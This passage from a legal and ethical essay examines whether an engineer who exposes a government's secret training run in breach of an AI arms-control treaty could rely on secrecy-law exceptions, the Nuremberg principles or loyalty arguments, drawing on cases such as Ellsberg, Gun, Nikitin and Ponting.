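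A German engineer who gives a newspaper proof of the run may be safer than one who writes confidentially to the treaty's inspectors, if the treaty counts as an arms limit. But section 93(2) covers only facts that violate the agreement. These probably include the run's date and size, but not the model's design or the site's security arrangements. A newspaper that printed everything could expose its source to prosecution for details unrelated to the breach.

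Even a careful engineer could face an ordinary secrecy charge, as Pätsch did. Germany's 2023 whistleblower law would be little help, because it excludes information that concerns national security.

Going to another government is equally dangerous whether or not the engineer can prove the breach. If the contact works for that government's intelligence service, the engineer also risks prosecution under section 99, which punishes intelligence work against Germany even if the information is not a state secret.

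### The American ban on classifying to conceal

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for classifying national security information in the United States. It was still in force in 2025, but a president can replace it at any time without Congress. Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment.

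This covers every violation of law, so it seems broader than the German rule, but it concerns the official's purpose in classifying a fact, whereas section 93(2) concerns the fact itself. A department could say that it classified the training run to keep rivals from learning what its model could do. If that was a genuine reason, the classification could stand even though it also hid a breach. In *ACLU v. Department of Defense* (2011), a federal appeals court let the government withhold details of CIA interrogations even though the president had since prohibited the techniques. The engineer would need evidence of motive, such as a memo proposing to classify the run because the treaty body might otherwise find out.

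Such a memo would still be a weak defence in a criminal trial. The order instructs officials and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The main Espionage Act provisions do not depend on classification, so they can cover a wrongly classified document. The improper classification would support the argument from *Gorin* that there was no occasion for secrecy, but a judge might not let the jury hear much about the treaty.

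The order gives the engineer a different remedy. It encourages people with authorised access to challenge a classification they believe in good faith to be improper, and requires agencies to protect them from retribution. They can appeal to an interagency panel. Officials who knowingly misuse classification can face sanctions, including dismissal. A challenge would put the engineer's objection on record without disclosing anything to an outsider. But the panel rules only on classification, so it could not order the run to stop. It is also unclear, as it is under American whistleblower law, whether breaching a treaty that has no implementing law counts as a "violation of law".

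### Russia's list of facts that may not be secret

Russia's 1993 Law on State Secrets takes a third approach, listing in Article 7 subjects that officials may not classify. These include disasters that threaten public safety, the state of the environment, violations of human rights, and breaches of the law by state bodies and their officials. Officials who classify such facts are liable, and citizens can challenge the decision in court. Because the constitution makes treaties part of Russian law, an engineer could argue that an undeclared run is a breach by a state body and so cannot be a secret. Unlike Germany's rule, Article 7 is not limited to arms control, and on paper it is the most generous of the three.

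Two well-known cases appear to support the engineer, but neither tested this argument. Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the Soviet Union's most advanced nerve agents. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had continued to develop such weapons while negotiating to ban them. The security service arrested Mirzayanov the following month. His closed trial began in January 1994. In March, after protests in Russia and abroad, prosecutors dropped the case on the ground that he had committed no crime.

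Mirzayanov exposed bad faith in a negotiation, not the breach of a ratified treaty. When he published in 1992, the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet open for signature and Article 7 did not exist. Russia ratified the convention only in November 1997. One of the prosecution's main weaknesses was that it relied on unpublished lists of secrets, some of which the authorities drew up after his article appeared.

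Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer and nuclear safety inspector, helped the Norwegian environmental organisation Bellona write a report on radioactive contamination from Russia's Northern Fleet. The security service arrested him in February 1996, and prosecutors charged him with treason and disclosing state secrets. A St Petersburg court acquitted him in December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2000.

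The report fitted Article 7 well because it concerned the environment and public safety. But the acquittal depended heavily on a defect in the charges. Prosecutors had relied on secret and retroactive military decrees, although the constitution requires a federal law to define state secrets and forbids courts to apply unpublished rules that affect people's rights. Russia has since added a list of secret subjects to its statute, so an engineer today could not count on the same defect.

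The navy journalist Grigory Pasko had less success. He had reported on the Pacific Fleet's dumping of radioactive waste and worked with Japanese media. In December 2001 a military court sentenced him to four years for treason. The court believed he meant to pass notes from a meeting of naval commanders to Japanese contacts, and it treated the notes as secret despite his environmental reporting.

Russia also amended its law in 2022, after these cases, to create a separate crime of confidential cooperation with a foreign state or an international or foreign organisation against Russia's security, punishable by up to eight years in prison. This charge does not require a state secret, so a court could accept that Article 7 barred the ministry from classifying the run and still convict the engineer for contacting the treaty body.

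## Nuremberg duties and the Pentagon Papers

An insider whose national law gives no right to disclose may appeal to international law instead. The usual authority is the 1946 Nuremberg judgment against the leaders of Nazi Germany, in which an Allied court held that individuals have duties under international law that override obedience to their own state. Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo relied on this duty in the early 1970s after copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Their trial ended before any court ruled on the argument. The engineer would find the argument harder to use, because individuals can go to prison for waging an aggressive war, whereas breaking a treaty on AI training would normally be a wrong by the state alone.

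### What the Nuremberg judges held

The defendants argued that international law binds only states, and that they had in any case obeyed Hitler's orders. The judges rejected both arguments. They reasoned that people, not abstract entities, commit crimes, so a court can enforce international law only by punishing the individuals responsible. They added that "individuals have international duties which transcend the national obligations of obedience".

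Protesters have quoted that sentence ever since, often to claim more than it meant. The judges were explaining why obedience could not excuse people who had committed crimes, not deciding whether someone who disobeys can escape punishment at home. Patterson (1972), in *The Principles of Nurnberg as a Defense to Civil Disobedience*, gives the sentence with "rights" in place of "duties" when he describes the first American case to rely on it. The difference matters because a right to disobey would help a leaker far more than a duty not to commit crimes.

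In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated the Nuremberg judgment as seven principles. Its *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* holds anyone who commits a crime under international law responsible for it, even if national law sets no penalty. An order from a government or a superior is no defence if the person had a real moral choice. The principles cover war crimes, crimes against humanity and crimes against peace, as well as complicity in any of them. A crime against peace means planning, preparing, starting or waging a war of aggression or a war in violation of treaties. Breaking a treaty is therefore a crime against peace only if the breach takes the form of a war.

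The Nuremberg Principles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the judgment in 1946, but the International Law Commission decided that its task was to formulate them, not to assess whether they were law. The commission then sent them to the Assembly without a recommendation. One member, Manley Hudson, abstained partly because this left their legal standing in doubt. Few international lawyers now dispute the central rule that individuals answer for international crimes.

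American judges heard twelve further trials at Nuremberg, in which many lower-ranking defendants pleaded superior orders. Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law*, finds that most of these courts gave weight to an order only if the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was illegal. A defendant who did know could still plead duress, but only over a threat of physical violence. By that standard, fear of losing a job or a clearance would not excuse the engineer for taking part in an international crime.

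### Refusing, being allowed to speak and having to speak

People who invoke Nuremberg often merge three claims: that a person must not take part in an international crime, that a person may disclose one despite secrecy laws, and that a person must disclose it. The judgment and the Principles clearly support the duty not to take part, but they set out neither a permission nor a duty to disclose.

Richard Falk, an American international lawyer, developed the Nuremberg defence for opponents of the Vietnam War. In *Julian Assange*, a blog post about the WikiLeaks founder's arrest, he argues that everyone has both a right and a duty to help expose violations of international criminal law. He describes this "Nuremberg Obligation" as moral, if not legal, but quickly goes on to suggest that one could reasonably treat it as legal too. He relies on the principle that complicity is a crime, but that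 principle does not make keeping quiet a form of complicity. Campbell (1986), in *The Nuremberg Defense to Charges of Domestic Crime*, sympathised with people who broke the law to protest against nuclear weapons, but conceded that no international tribunal had treated a citizen's passivity as criminal complicity.

### The diplomat who did not warn Moscow

The United States Military Tribunals' *Judgment in Ministries Case*, delivered at Nuremberg in April 1949, considered whether an official must warn the intended victim of a war. It dealt with senior officials of the German government, including Ernst von Weizsäcker, who had been second only to the foreign minister in the Foreign Office. Around Christmas 1940 he learnt that Hitler meant to attack the Soviet Union. The following April he advised the foreign minister in writing against the attack, but he did not tell the Soviet ambassador about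 it.

The judges refused to convict Weizsäcker for that silence. He could have spoken to the ambassador only through an interpreter, who might have betrayed him. Hitler might still have changed his mind. They thought a warning would not have stopped the invasion but would have led to the deaths of thousands of young Germans who had no part in planning it. They concluded in the *Judgment* that it is not a crime to withhold a warning that would let a prospective enemy make military preparations.

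Officials still had some duty to act. The judges held that a person who knows of a coming war of aggression must use whatever powers and functions they have to prevent it. In Weizsäcker's case, that meant giving advice inside the ministry, which he had done. The judges were more skeptical of defendants who claimed they had been unable to resign. They wrote that no superior would have kept an official who constantly objected to criminal programmes, and that each defendant had said as little as he could.

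They also held that anyone with a duty to speak the truth becomes an accessory to a crime by concealing it or inventing evidence of their government's innocence. This rule could apply to an official who signs a state's declarations to a treaty body, if the hidden conduct is a crime. It would probably not cover an engineer whose job does not include making declarations.

The court did not hold Weizsäcker strictly to any duty of candour. After a German aircraft carrying invasion plans came down in Belgium in January 1940, he told the Belgian ambassador that he saw no particular cause for alarm and knew of the incident only from the press. The judges called these statements deceptive, but acquitted him over the invasion of the Low Countries because he had advised against it. They convicted him on other charges, including his part in the deportation of Jews from France.

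Weizsäcker had also warned the Western powers earlier about Hitler's plans, and the judges mentioned this in his favour. But he was on trial for helping Hitler, not for betraying German secrets, so they did not have to decide whether German secrecy law would still have applied. An insider could cite the case to show that warning foreigners can be honourable, but it does not establish a legal right to do so.

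Some of the court's reasons apply poorly to the engineer. A treaty body would respond to a report by asking for an inspection, not by preparing for battle, and the report might stop the run. An AI treaty could sensibly impose a duty to report where the judges of 1949 saw none, but its drafters would have to write that duty into the treaty.

### What Ellsberg and Russo did

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, commissioned the Vietnam study in June 1967. *The Pentagon Papers Case* (Rudenstine, 1991) describes it as a top secret study that covered the years 1945 to 1968 and filled 47 volumes. Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, had written part of it. He had access to a copy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the armed forces. In October 1969 he began photocopying it at night with help from Russo, a former RAND colleague.

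Ellsberg first gave much of the study to J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and approached other senators, but they would not make it public. He then turned to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at the New York Times, which began publishing excerpts on 13 June 1971. When a court ordered the newspaper to stop, Ellsberg passed copies to the Washington Post and other papers.

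Ellsberg withheld from the newspapers four volumes on diplomatic contacts with North Vietnam because he did not want to disrupt efforts to negotiate an end to the war. Rudenstine notes that none of the three editions published in 1971 contained these volumes. An engineer could likewise withhold the model's design. Ellsberg also had the advantage of leaking a study that ended in 1968, whereas the engineer would be exposing work still in progress.

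President Richard Nixon told an aide on the first day of publication that giving the study to the newspaper was "criminally traitorous". Prosecutors charged Ellsberg and Russo with conspiracy, theft of government property and offences under the Espionage Act, but not with treason. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison and Russo up to 35.

The trial of Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo opened in Los Angeles in January 1973 before Judge Matthew Byrne. That spring the court learned that a team working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, looking for damaging material. The FBI had also recorded Ellsberg on a wiretap, and the government could not find the records. During the trial, one of Nixon's closest advisers had asked Byrne about his interest in becoming director of the FBI. On 11 May Byrne dismissed all the charges because of the government's misconduct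 and barred a new trial. The jury never reached a verdict, so neither defendant won on the ground that the disclosure was lawful.

### What the Supreme Court left open

The criminal trial was separate from *New York Times v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided on 30 June 1971. In that case, the government sought prior restraints, which are court orders that stop the press from publishing something, against the New York Times and the Washington Post. The justices ruled for the newspapers six to three, and all nine wrote their own opinions. Their short joint opinion held only that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

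Rudenstine argues from White House notes and court records that national security concerns had a substantial part in the government's decision to sue. Many commentators had assumed that the government lost because it had little evidence and was mainly trying to intimidate the press. On his reading, the justices let the newspapers publish despite reasonable objections, so the case protects newspapers even more than people usually suppose.

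The Pentagon Papers ruling did not protect Ellsberg. He was not a party to the case, and the Court did not decide whether he had committed a crime. Justices Byron White and Potter Stewart, who both voted for the newspapers, thought the government might still be able to prosecute after publication even where it could not prevent it. An American newspaper that received the engineer's files could cite the ruling if the government tried to stop the story, but the engineer could not use it as a defence to an Espionage Act charge.

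### Falk's argument for the defendants

Falk had a personal connection to the affair. A grand jury in Massachusetts subpoenaed him in August 1971, and his lawyers, Levine and Shapiro (1971), in *United States v. Falk Brief on Motion to Quash Subpoena*, argued that testifying would destroy the confidential relationships on which his research depended. Andersson (2017) reprints the essay in which Falk set out the defence, *The Nuremberg Defense in the Pentagon Papers Case*. It has four main premises:

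1. The study contained strong evidence for a reasonable belief that the United States was violating international law in Vietnam.
2. Ellsberg and Russo could reasonably infer that they were accessories to these violations, for which an international court could have indicted them.
3. Disclosing part of the study was a reasonable way to end their complicity.
4. The secrecy laws amounted to superior orders, which are no defence to an international crime, so they had to yield.

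Falk made the first premise easier to defend by claiming only a reasonable belief. A national court could have accepted it without declaring the president a war criminal. But the Nuremberg courts, whose precedents the 1973 defendants were relying on, asked whether a war had in fact been aggressive.

The claim of complicity is weaker. Patterson identifies three conditions that the Nuremberg courts set for convicting someone of a crime against peace. The person had to know that a specific aggressive war was planned or under way, take part in it, and hold a position high enough to influence policy. Ellsberg could meet the knowledge condition far better than an ordinary protester, since he had worked in the Pentagon and read the documents. But he had been an adviser and Russo a researcher, and neither had decided policy. The International Law Commission likewise understood the "waging" of aggressive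 war to cover only senior officers and officials. An international prosecutor would probably not have charged either man with a crime against peace.

It is also unclear why they had to disclose the study to end their complicity. Ellsberg had left RAND in 1970, more than a year before the first article appeared. If his work had made him an accessory, leaving was arguably enough. Falk could reply that hiding evidence of the crime was also participation, and the Ministries judges treated some concealment that way. But their rule applied to people who already had a duty to speak, whereas Ellsberg and Russo had promised to keep the material secret.

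The comparison between secrecy laws and superior orders has a similar gap. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners cannot obey both his commander and international law, but an analyst can usually obey both a secrecy law and international law by refusing to work on the war and saying nothing about it in public. Secrecy laws and international law conflict only if international law requires disclosure, or at least permits it in a way that national courts must respect, and the Nuremberg cases establish neither the duty nor the permission.

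Falk's best argument was that if an international court could punish people for helping with a war, it was only fair for their own courts to let them show that they were trying to stop helping. He also thought that national courts should give action to prevent international crimes priority over conflicting national law. Those are good reasons for a legislature to create a defence, but a trial judge in 1973 would have had to create it without much precedent.

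Byrne never gave a final ruling on the defence, although Falk wrote that the judge's interim rulings suggested how he would have decided. Ellsberg later recalled that when his lawyer asked him in court why he had copied the study, Byrne upheld the prosecutor's objection that the question was irrelevant. A judge who considered motive irrelevant would probably have kept the Nuremberg argument from the jury as well.

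### Other courts and other versions

American judges had already heard the Nuremberg defence in several cases about the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Patterson describes how they rejected it each time:

| Case | What the defendants had done | Why the defence failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Farmer v. United States* (1958) | Resisted paying income tax during the Korean War | The question belonged to Congress and the president |
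| *People v. Bloom* (1966) | Held a sit-in at a military draft office | The defence was irrelevant to a charge of trespass |
| *United States v. Mitchell* (1966) | Refused to join the armed forces | The question belonged to Congress and the president |
| *United States v. Berrigan* (1968) | Poured blood on draft records | The same reason, and the defendants were not directly involved in the war |
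| *United States v. Sisson* (1968) | Refused to join the armed forces | A national court could not establish the facts during a war, and probably could not judge them impartially |

Most of these judges avoided deciding whether the war was lawful. Patterson thinks they could have given a simpler answer, that none of the defendants was important enough to be guilty of waging it. He leaves open what a court should do with a defendant who had shaped national policy. None of the defendants had disclosed secrets, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how a court would have treated Ellsberg.

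Campbell proposed a version that avoids the problem of rank. His defendants would argue that officials and weapons makers were committing an international crime, and that the ordinary law allows citizens to take reasonable steps to prevent crime. They would not claim that they risked becoming criminals themselves, and would need only a reasonable belief that the crime was happening. This version suits disclosure better than Falk's, because a whistleblower normally wants to stop other people's wrongdoing.

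Courts have not been receptive to this version. In 1985 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to allow a similar defence to the Plowshares Eight, activists who had damaged missile parts at a factory. In *R v Jones* (2006), protesters who had tried to disrupt operations at a British air base before the 2003 invasion of Iraq relied on a statute that permits reasonable force to prevent a crime. The House of Lords accepted that aggression was a crime under international law but held that it was not one under English law, because creating new crimes is a matter for Parliament. The protesters had therefore not been trying to prevent a "crime" within the meaning of the statute.

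### Katharine Gun

Katharine Gun's case is closer to the engineer's because she disclosed a secret operation that probably breached treaties. She was a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In January 2003 she saw an email in which an American intelligence official asked for British help in spying on UN delegations. The targets included six Security Council members whose votes could have helped authorise an invasion of Iraq. Britain and the United States had ratified treaties that protect the UN and its diplomats from such interference.

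Gun gave the email to a friend, and it reached the Observer newspaper, which published it on 2 March. She soon admitted the leak to her employer. In November prosecutors charged her under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act, which they had also used to charge David Shayler.

Gun's lawyers planned to argue necessity, claiming that she had acted to prevent deaths in an unlawful war. The defence had some legal support. In 2001 the Court of Appeal had accepted in Shayler's case that necessity could in principle excuse an offence under the Official Secrets Act, although the House of Lords did not endorse that view. Her lawyers also asked for the government's legal advice on the war. On 25 February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence and the case ended.

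Many people suspected that ministers wanted to keep the legal advice secret. Ken Macdonald, the chief prosecutor at the time, said in 2019 that a fair trial would have required disclosures harmful to national security. Either explanation suggests that a defence that challenges the government's conduct, whatever its legal merits, can make a prosecution damaging to the state. That defence set no precedent in Gun's case or Ellsberg's, and an engineer could not count on prosecutors dropping the case as they did for Gun.

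### Would the defence work for an AI treaty?

To use the Nuremberg defence, the engineer would have to show that the hidden training run was an international crime for which individuals are responsible, not just a breach of a treaty. A state that breaks a treaty must normally stop the breach and repair the harm, but the officials involved do not become international criminals for that reason alone. The Ministries judges tried invasions and wars as crimes against peace. They mentioned only as background that Germany had secretly violated the disarmament terms of Versailles, the kind of breach that Carl von Ossietzky's weekly had reported in 1929.

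The engineer's lawyer could answer with another part of the same judgment. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, set no penalties for individuals, yet the judges held individuals guilty of waging wars that violated it. They pointed out that the treaties on prisoners of war set no penalties either, although nobody doubted that courts could punish the murder of a prisoner. So breaching a treaty can involve a crime even if the treaty has no criminal clause.

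This reasoning does not extend easily to an undeclared training run. The judges believed that civilised states had regarded aggressive war as wrong for centuries, and killing a prisoner is murder under almost any legal system. Such a run is wrong mainly because a treaty requires states to declare it. Modern international criminal law also leaves judges less room to extend old crimes to new conduct. The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, limits the court to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and forbids judges to widen the definition of a crime by analogy.

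A run that was part of preparing for an aggressive war would be a harder case. The leaders who planned the war might be criminals, but the engineer probably would not be. In one of the later Nuremberg trials, the judges refused to extend guilt to farmers who grew more food for the army or housewives who saved fat for munitions. An engineer is closer to the war effort than they were, but still does not decide policy. Campbell's argument about preventing other people's crimes would fit this case better than Falk's, if a national court allowed it.

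An AI treaty could make it an international crime to order or knowingly carry out a prohibited training run. The Genocide Convention of 1948 is a precedent, since it requires states to punish individuals for genocide, whether they are rulers, officials or private citizens. If an implementing law instead made the run a crime only under national law, that would remove the obstacle in *R v Jones*, but the engineer would then be relying on national law and would gain little from Nuremberg.

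Whether the engineer who ran the chips could claim to be escaping complicity would depend largely on how the crime was defined. If it consisted only of failing to file a declaration, the guilty person would probably be the official responsible for filing, not the engineer. If it covered only leaders, as the crime of aggression does under the Rome Statute, the engineer could not make that claim. If it covered everyone who knowingly worked on an undeclared run, the engineer would have a stronger case than Ellsberg had. The engineer would have taken part directly, and a court could compare the run with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP much more easily than it could decide whether the Vietnam War was aggressive.

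Even then, the engineer could avoid committing the crime by refusing to work on the run. A court would still need another legal basis, in the treaty or in national law, to excuse the engineer for telling anyone about it.

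## Loyalty to the government, the law or humanity

A court could convict the engineer for doing something morally right. People who call the engineer a traitor usually mean that the engineer let the country down, which is a moral charge. Whether it is fair depends on what the engineer owed loyalty to, and on whether someone can be loyal to a state while exposing what its government is doing.

### What a person can be loyal to

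John Kleinig's *Loyalty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a working definition of loyalty as a disposition to stay committed to a person or group that one values for its own sake. A loyal person protects that group's interests, or at least does not endanger them, even at some personal sacrifice. Loyalty does not require obedience. Kleinig gives the example of a loyal opposition, which tries to correct what it is loyal to without rebelling. He also describes how subjects who despised a corrupt king answered charges of treason by professing loyalty to the institution of kingship. The engineer would be making a similar distinction between the state and the ministry.

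The engineer could be loyal to at least four things: the government in office, the constitution, the people, and humanity. An engineer loyal to the government has the clearest instructions, because the government can issue orders. But governments change, and a civil servant who serves each new one faithfully is probably loyal to the system that puts governments in office rather than to any one of them.

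Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be loyal to a constitution. Some hold that one can be loyal only to people and groups, and that sticking to principles is better called integrity. Kleinig leans towards this view, but he adds that people usually identify with a group partly because they believe it shares their values. Loyalty to the constitution may then be loyalty to the country as its laws organise it. Loyalty to the people raises a different problem, since what they want may not be what is good for them, and an insider has no reliable way to ask them about a secret.

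Kleinig accepts that the whole human race could in theory be an object of loyalty. He cites Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein, who decides not to make a companion for his monster because doing so could endanger humanity. An engineer who feared what the secret model might do could reason the same way. But this loyalty does not depend on the treaty, and it gives the engineer's compatriots no more weight than anyone else, so it does little to answer the charge of letting the country down.

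A higher loyalty is an allegiance that a person ranks above allegiance to the government in office. The US Congress endorsed this idea in July 1958, when it adopted the Code of Ethics for Government Service. Under its first rule, people in government service should put loyalty to the highest moral principles and to country "above loyalty to persons, party, or Government department". Under other rules, they should uphold the law, never take part in evading it, and expose corruption wherever they find it.

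The engineer could quote the Code against a defence ministry, which is a government department. But Congress adopted the Code as a concurrent resolution, which does not have the force of law. The Code also leaves open who decides what loyalty to country requires. The ministry would say that it was protecting the country and that the engineer was helping the country's rivals.

Former president Lyndon Johnson reportedly called the disclosure of the Pentagon Papers close to treason. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, responded in a CBS interview in June 1971, ten days after the New York Times began publishing them. He thought Johnson's charge treated damage to one president's reputation as damage to the country, which was close to saying "I am the state". When Ellsberg surrendered to the authorities a few days later, he said that as a responsible citizen he could no longer help to hide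 the information from the American public.

In later interviews Ellsberg often said that he had sworn to support and defend the Constitution, and had sworn no oath to the president or to secrecy. On his account he had broken that oath years earlier, by keeping quiet while officials misled Congress and the public about the war. His loyalty lay with the Constitution and the people, and he thought both required the same thing. An engineer employed by a contractor may have signed only a secrecy agreement. Without such an oath, the engineer could not use this part of Ellsberg's defence.

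### The compliance argument, step by step

The claim that the engineer upholds the country's own commitment can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The state bound itself to the treaty through its own lawful procedure.
2. Loyalty to a state includes loyalty to its lawful commitments.
3. Hiding a breach of the treaty defeats those commitments.
4. Disclosing the breach serves them.
5. So disclosing the breach does not betray the state.

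Critics seldom deny that the state bound itself by ratifying the treaty, but they dispute what ratification allows an employee to do years later. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), stresses that voters give elected leaders, not individual officials, the authority to decide what must stay secret. An official who leaks substitutes a private judgement for the leaders' judgement, and voters cannot remove that official at the next election.

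The engineer can reply that disclosure does not overrule the government, which can still defend the run in public, give notice of withdrawal, or stop. It loses only the ability to break the treaty in secret. The reply is good but incomplete, because the engineer knows that disclosure will end a policy of secret cheating. It therefore depends on the ministry having had no authority to cheat, which is easier to show where ratification or an implementing law has made the duty part of domestic law.

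Sagar would accept unauthorised disclosure where it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear evidence, does not threaten public safety out of proportion to its value, and goes no further than necessary. He also wants officials to identify themselves, so that others can examine their motives. The engineer could meet most of these conditions with a short signed report. Signing it would be the riskiest part, especially in a country where the penalty is life in prison.

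**Loyalty covers lawful commitments.** If a rival state is already training larger models in secret, a loyal citizen might not hold their own state to the treaty, just as a loyal friend does not hold someone to a bargain that the other side has abandoned. Strict compliance could expose the engineer's compatriots to a danger that the treaty was supposed to remove.

Under the law of treaties, a state can respond to another party's material breach by suspending the treaty. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires it to notify the other parties first, normally at least three months ahead unless the matter is especially urgent. A government that did this would be acting within its commitments. A hidden run, by contrast, deceives the parties that complied as much as the one that cheated.

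The ministry might answer that it cannot accuse the rival without exposing the spy who caught it. This is probably the ministry's best argument for secrecy, and an engineer who sees one training run cannot tell whether it is true. The engineer therefore has a strong reason to go first to someone at home who is cleared to see the intelligence, even if that person seems unlikely to help. If a genuinely independent inspector general reviewed the evidence and found that the rival was cheating, the engineer's case for going abroad would be much weaker.

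**Hiding the breach defeats the commitment.** If the treaty requires the state to declare a run, this premise is nearly true by definition, because the state breaks that duty by hiding the run. The main risk is that there was no breach. If the ministry's narrower reading of the treaty turns out to be right, as it might for the two-stage run described earlier, the engineer will have exposed a lawful secret.

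An honest mistake of this kind is not obviously disloyal. Kleinig associates disloyalty with abandoning someone for selfish or hypocritical reasons, and the engineer would have done neither. But the country would suffer the same harm either way, so good intentions are not enough. Kleinig suggests asking several things before anyone blows the whistle:

- whether it is a last resort
- whether the wrongdoing is serious enough
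- whether the evidence could withstand public scrutiny
- whether the person's role gives them a special responsibility to act
- whether speaking out is likely to change anything.

He thinks motive matters more to whether the whistleblower deserves praise than to whether the disclosure is justified. An engineer who has only a suspicion about the treaty's wording, however sincere, fails the test of evidence.

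Disclosing a breach serves the state's treaty commitment. A disclosure may give a rival an advantage, but the state agreed to give up some of that advantage when it promised to declare large training runs. That promise covers only the run itself, not the model's design.

A more serious problem is that the disclosure may destroy the treaty. The other parties could treat the breach as a reason to leave, and a rival looking for an excuse would have one. German diplomats feared something like this in the 1920s, when they had treason cases suspended to protect the Locarno negotiations. Even a treaty that survives only through deception has some value, because the other parties are still restraining themselves, and the engineer would be risking that restraint. The prediction that disclosure would destroy the treaty will be true of some breaches and false of others.

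Some leaks bring about the correction the leaker wanted. Allan Kessing, a former Australian customs officer, gave journalists two confidential documents about drug offences and security failures at Sydney Airport. The government then appointed a committee, which recommended tighter security. Kessing still received a nine-month suspended sentence, according to the Australian Capital Territory Supreme Court's later judgment in *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024).

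Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion that the disclosure is not a betrayal does not quite follow. A person can keep one commitment to a party and still betray that party by breaking another. The engineer also made a binding promise to keep the ministry's secrets. The philosopher Eric Boot, in *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2019), treats leaking classified information as a wrong that needs a justification, partly because of such promises, although he thinks the public interest can sometimes justify it.

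David McBride, an Australian army lawyer who leaked secret documents, gave the usual answer when he told police that, in obtaining his security clearance, he had never promised to cover up government crimes. Most people would agree that a promise of secrecy has some such limit. But the state requires the promise so that employees do not each decide which secrets deserve protection, and it would be worth little if it lapsed whenever an employee disapproved. It seems more reasonable to say that the promise still counts but can be outweighed. Even then, it requires the engineer to try domestic channels and to make the narrowest disclosure that would work.

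The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in its fifth line. Disclosing a real breach, after trying domestic channels and without revealing more than necessary, does not necessarily betray the state. It still breaks a promise, and colleagues who kept theirs will feel betrayed.

### Treason that is also right

A critic could grant all of this and still call the engineer a traitor. The case of Hans Oster shows that the two judgements are compatible. In 1939 and 1940, Oster, a senior officer in German military intelligence, repeatedly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin when Germany planned to attack in the west. He was helping countries that his own army was about to invade, and German soldiers could have died as a result. Almost any definition of treason would cover this, yet few people now think he was wrong.

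Kleinig's article offers two ways to describe such a case. A state can behave badly enough to forfeit a person's loyalty, leaving nothing to betray, or it can keep its claim to loyalty but have that claim overridden by something more important. The first description suits Oster, who was acting against a criminal regime, but the second suits the engineer better, since a generally decent state does not lose all claim to loyalty by hiding one training run. The engineer might accept that the state has a legitimate complaint and still think reporting was right.

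Whether the word "treason" then adds anything depends on what makes treason wrong. In *Against Treason*, Westeren sets out the reasons for recent scepticism about the offence. Sabotage and killing are already crimes, and it is not obvious that someone who kills a soldier to help the enemy is more blameworthy than someone who kills a passer-by. If that is right, the moral case against the engineer consists of the harm the report does and the promise it breaks, and calling the report treason makes neither of them worse.

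Another approach holds that the wrong of treason lies in crossing the boundary between a political community and outsiders. *Punishing Disloyalty?* (Lee, 2012) connects both treason and espionage with crossing political boundaries. This approach would explain why people react so differently to the same disclosure depending on who receives it. An engineer who reports a breach to a rival's embassy crosses the boundary, but one who reports it to an inspector general does not. The treaty body is hard to place because the state moved the boundary when it agreed to send the body this information. That is probably the best reason to treat a report to the treaty body differently from a report to a rival, even if the rival eventually reads both.

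The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues in *Espionage, Ethics and Law* that spying is justified, and sometimes obligatory, but only as a means to prevent violations of fundamental moral rights. She applies similar reasoning to people who pass their own country's secrets to foreigners, and concludes that this kind of treason can be justified and even required.

Fabre's standard and the compliance argument can lead to different conclusions. If the undeclared run produces a harmless weather-forecasting model, the state has still broken its promise, so the compliance argument applies. But nobody's fundamental rights are at risk, so Fabre's standard would not permit the engineer to inform a foreign government. If instead the model could help to kill thousands of people and the state never ratified the treaty, the compliance argument does not apply, but Fabre's standard may well permit the disclosure.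 The engineer's moral position is strongest when the run both breaches the treaty and poses a serious danger.

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), the philosopher Candice Delmas calls unauthorised disclosure of state secrets a form of "political vigilantism", because it breaches the boundaries the state has drawn around its secrets. She thinks it can still be justified if it is suitably restrained and exposes something the public ought to know and discuss. Her reasoning favours going to the press, since a confidential message to the treaty body might leave citizens uninformed. The compliance argument favours going to the treaty body, to which the state owes the information. An engineer who wants to rely on both arguments would have to consider how the public at home will eventually find out.

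### Ponting and the interests of the state

In 1985 a British jury had to consider whether the interests of the state are the same as those of the government of the day. The defendant, Clive Ponting, was a senior official at the Ministry of Defence. In 1984 he had sent Tam Dalyell, an opposition member of parliament, two documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* during the Falklands War of 1982. The documents contradicted what ministers had told Parliament about the attack, which killed more than 300 sailors.

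Prosecutors charged Ponting under section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911. That section allowed an official to give information to a person to whom it was "in the interest of the State his duty to communicate it". Ponting said Dalyell was such a person. According to The Justice Gap, he argued that he had acted in the public interest, which need not be the same as the government's.

The judge, Anthony McCowan, disagreed. According to The Spectator's *Houdini Ponting*, he told the jury that Ponting was bound to keep the documents secret for the good of the state, and that the state's interests were the same as the current government's policy. Scottish Legal News' *Clive Ponting’s timely legal legacy* quotes him as saying "the public interest is what the government of the day says it is". He had indicated during the trial that he intended to instruct the jury to convict, according to a parliamentary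 question in Hansard (1985).

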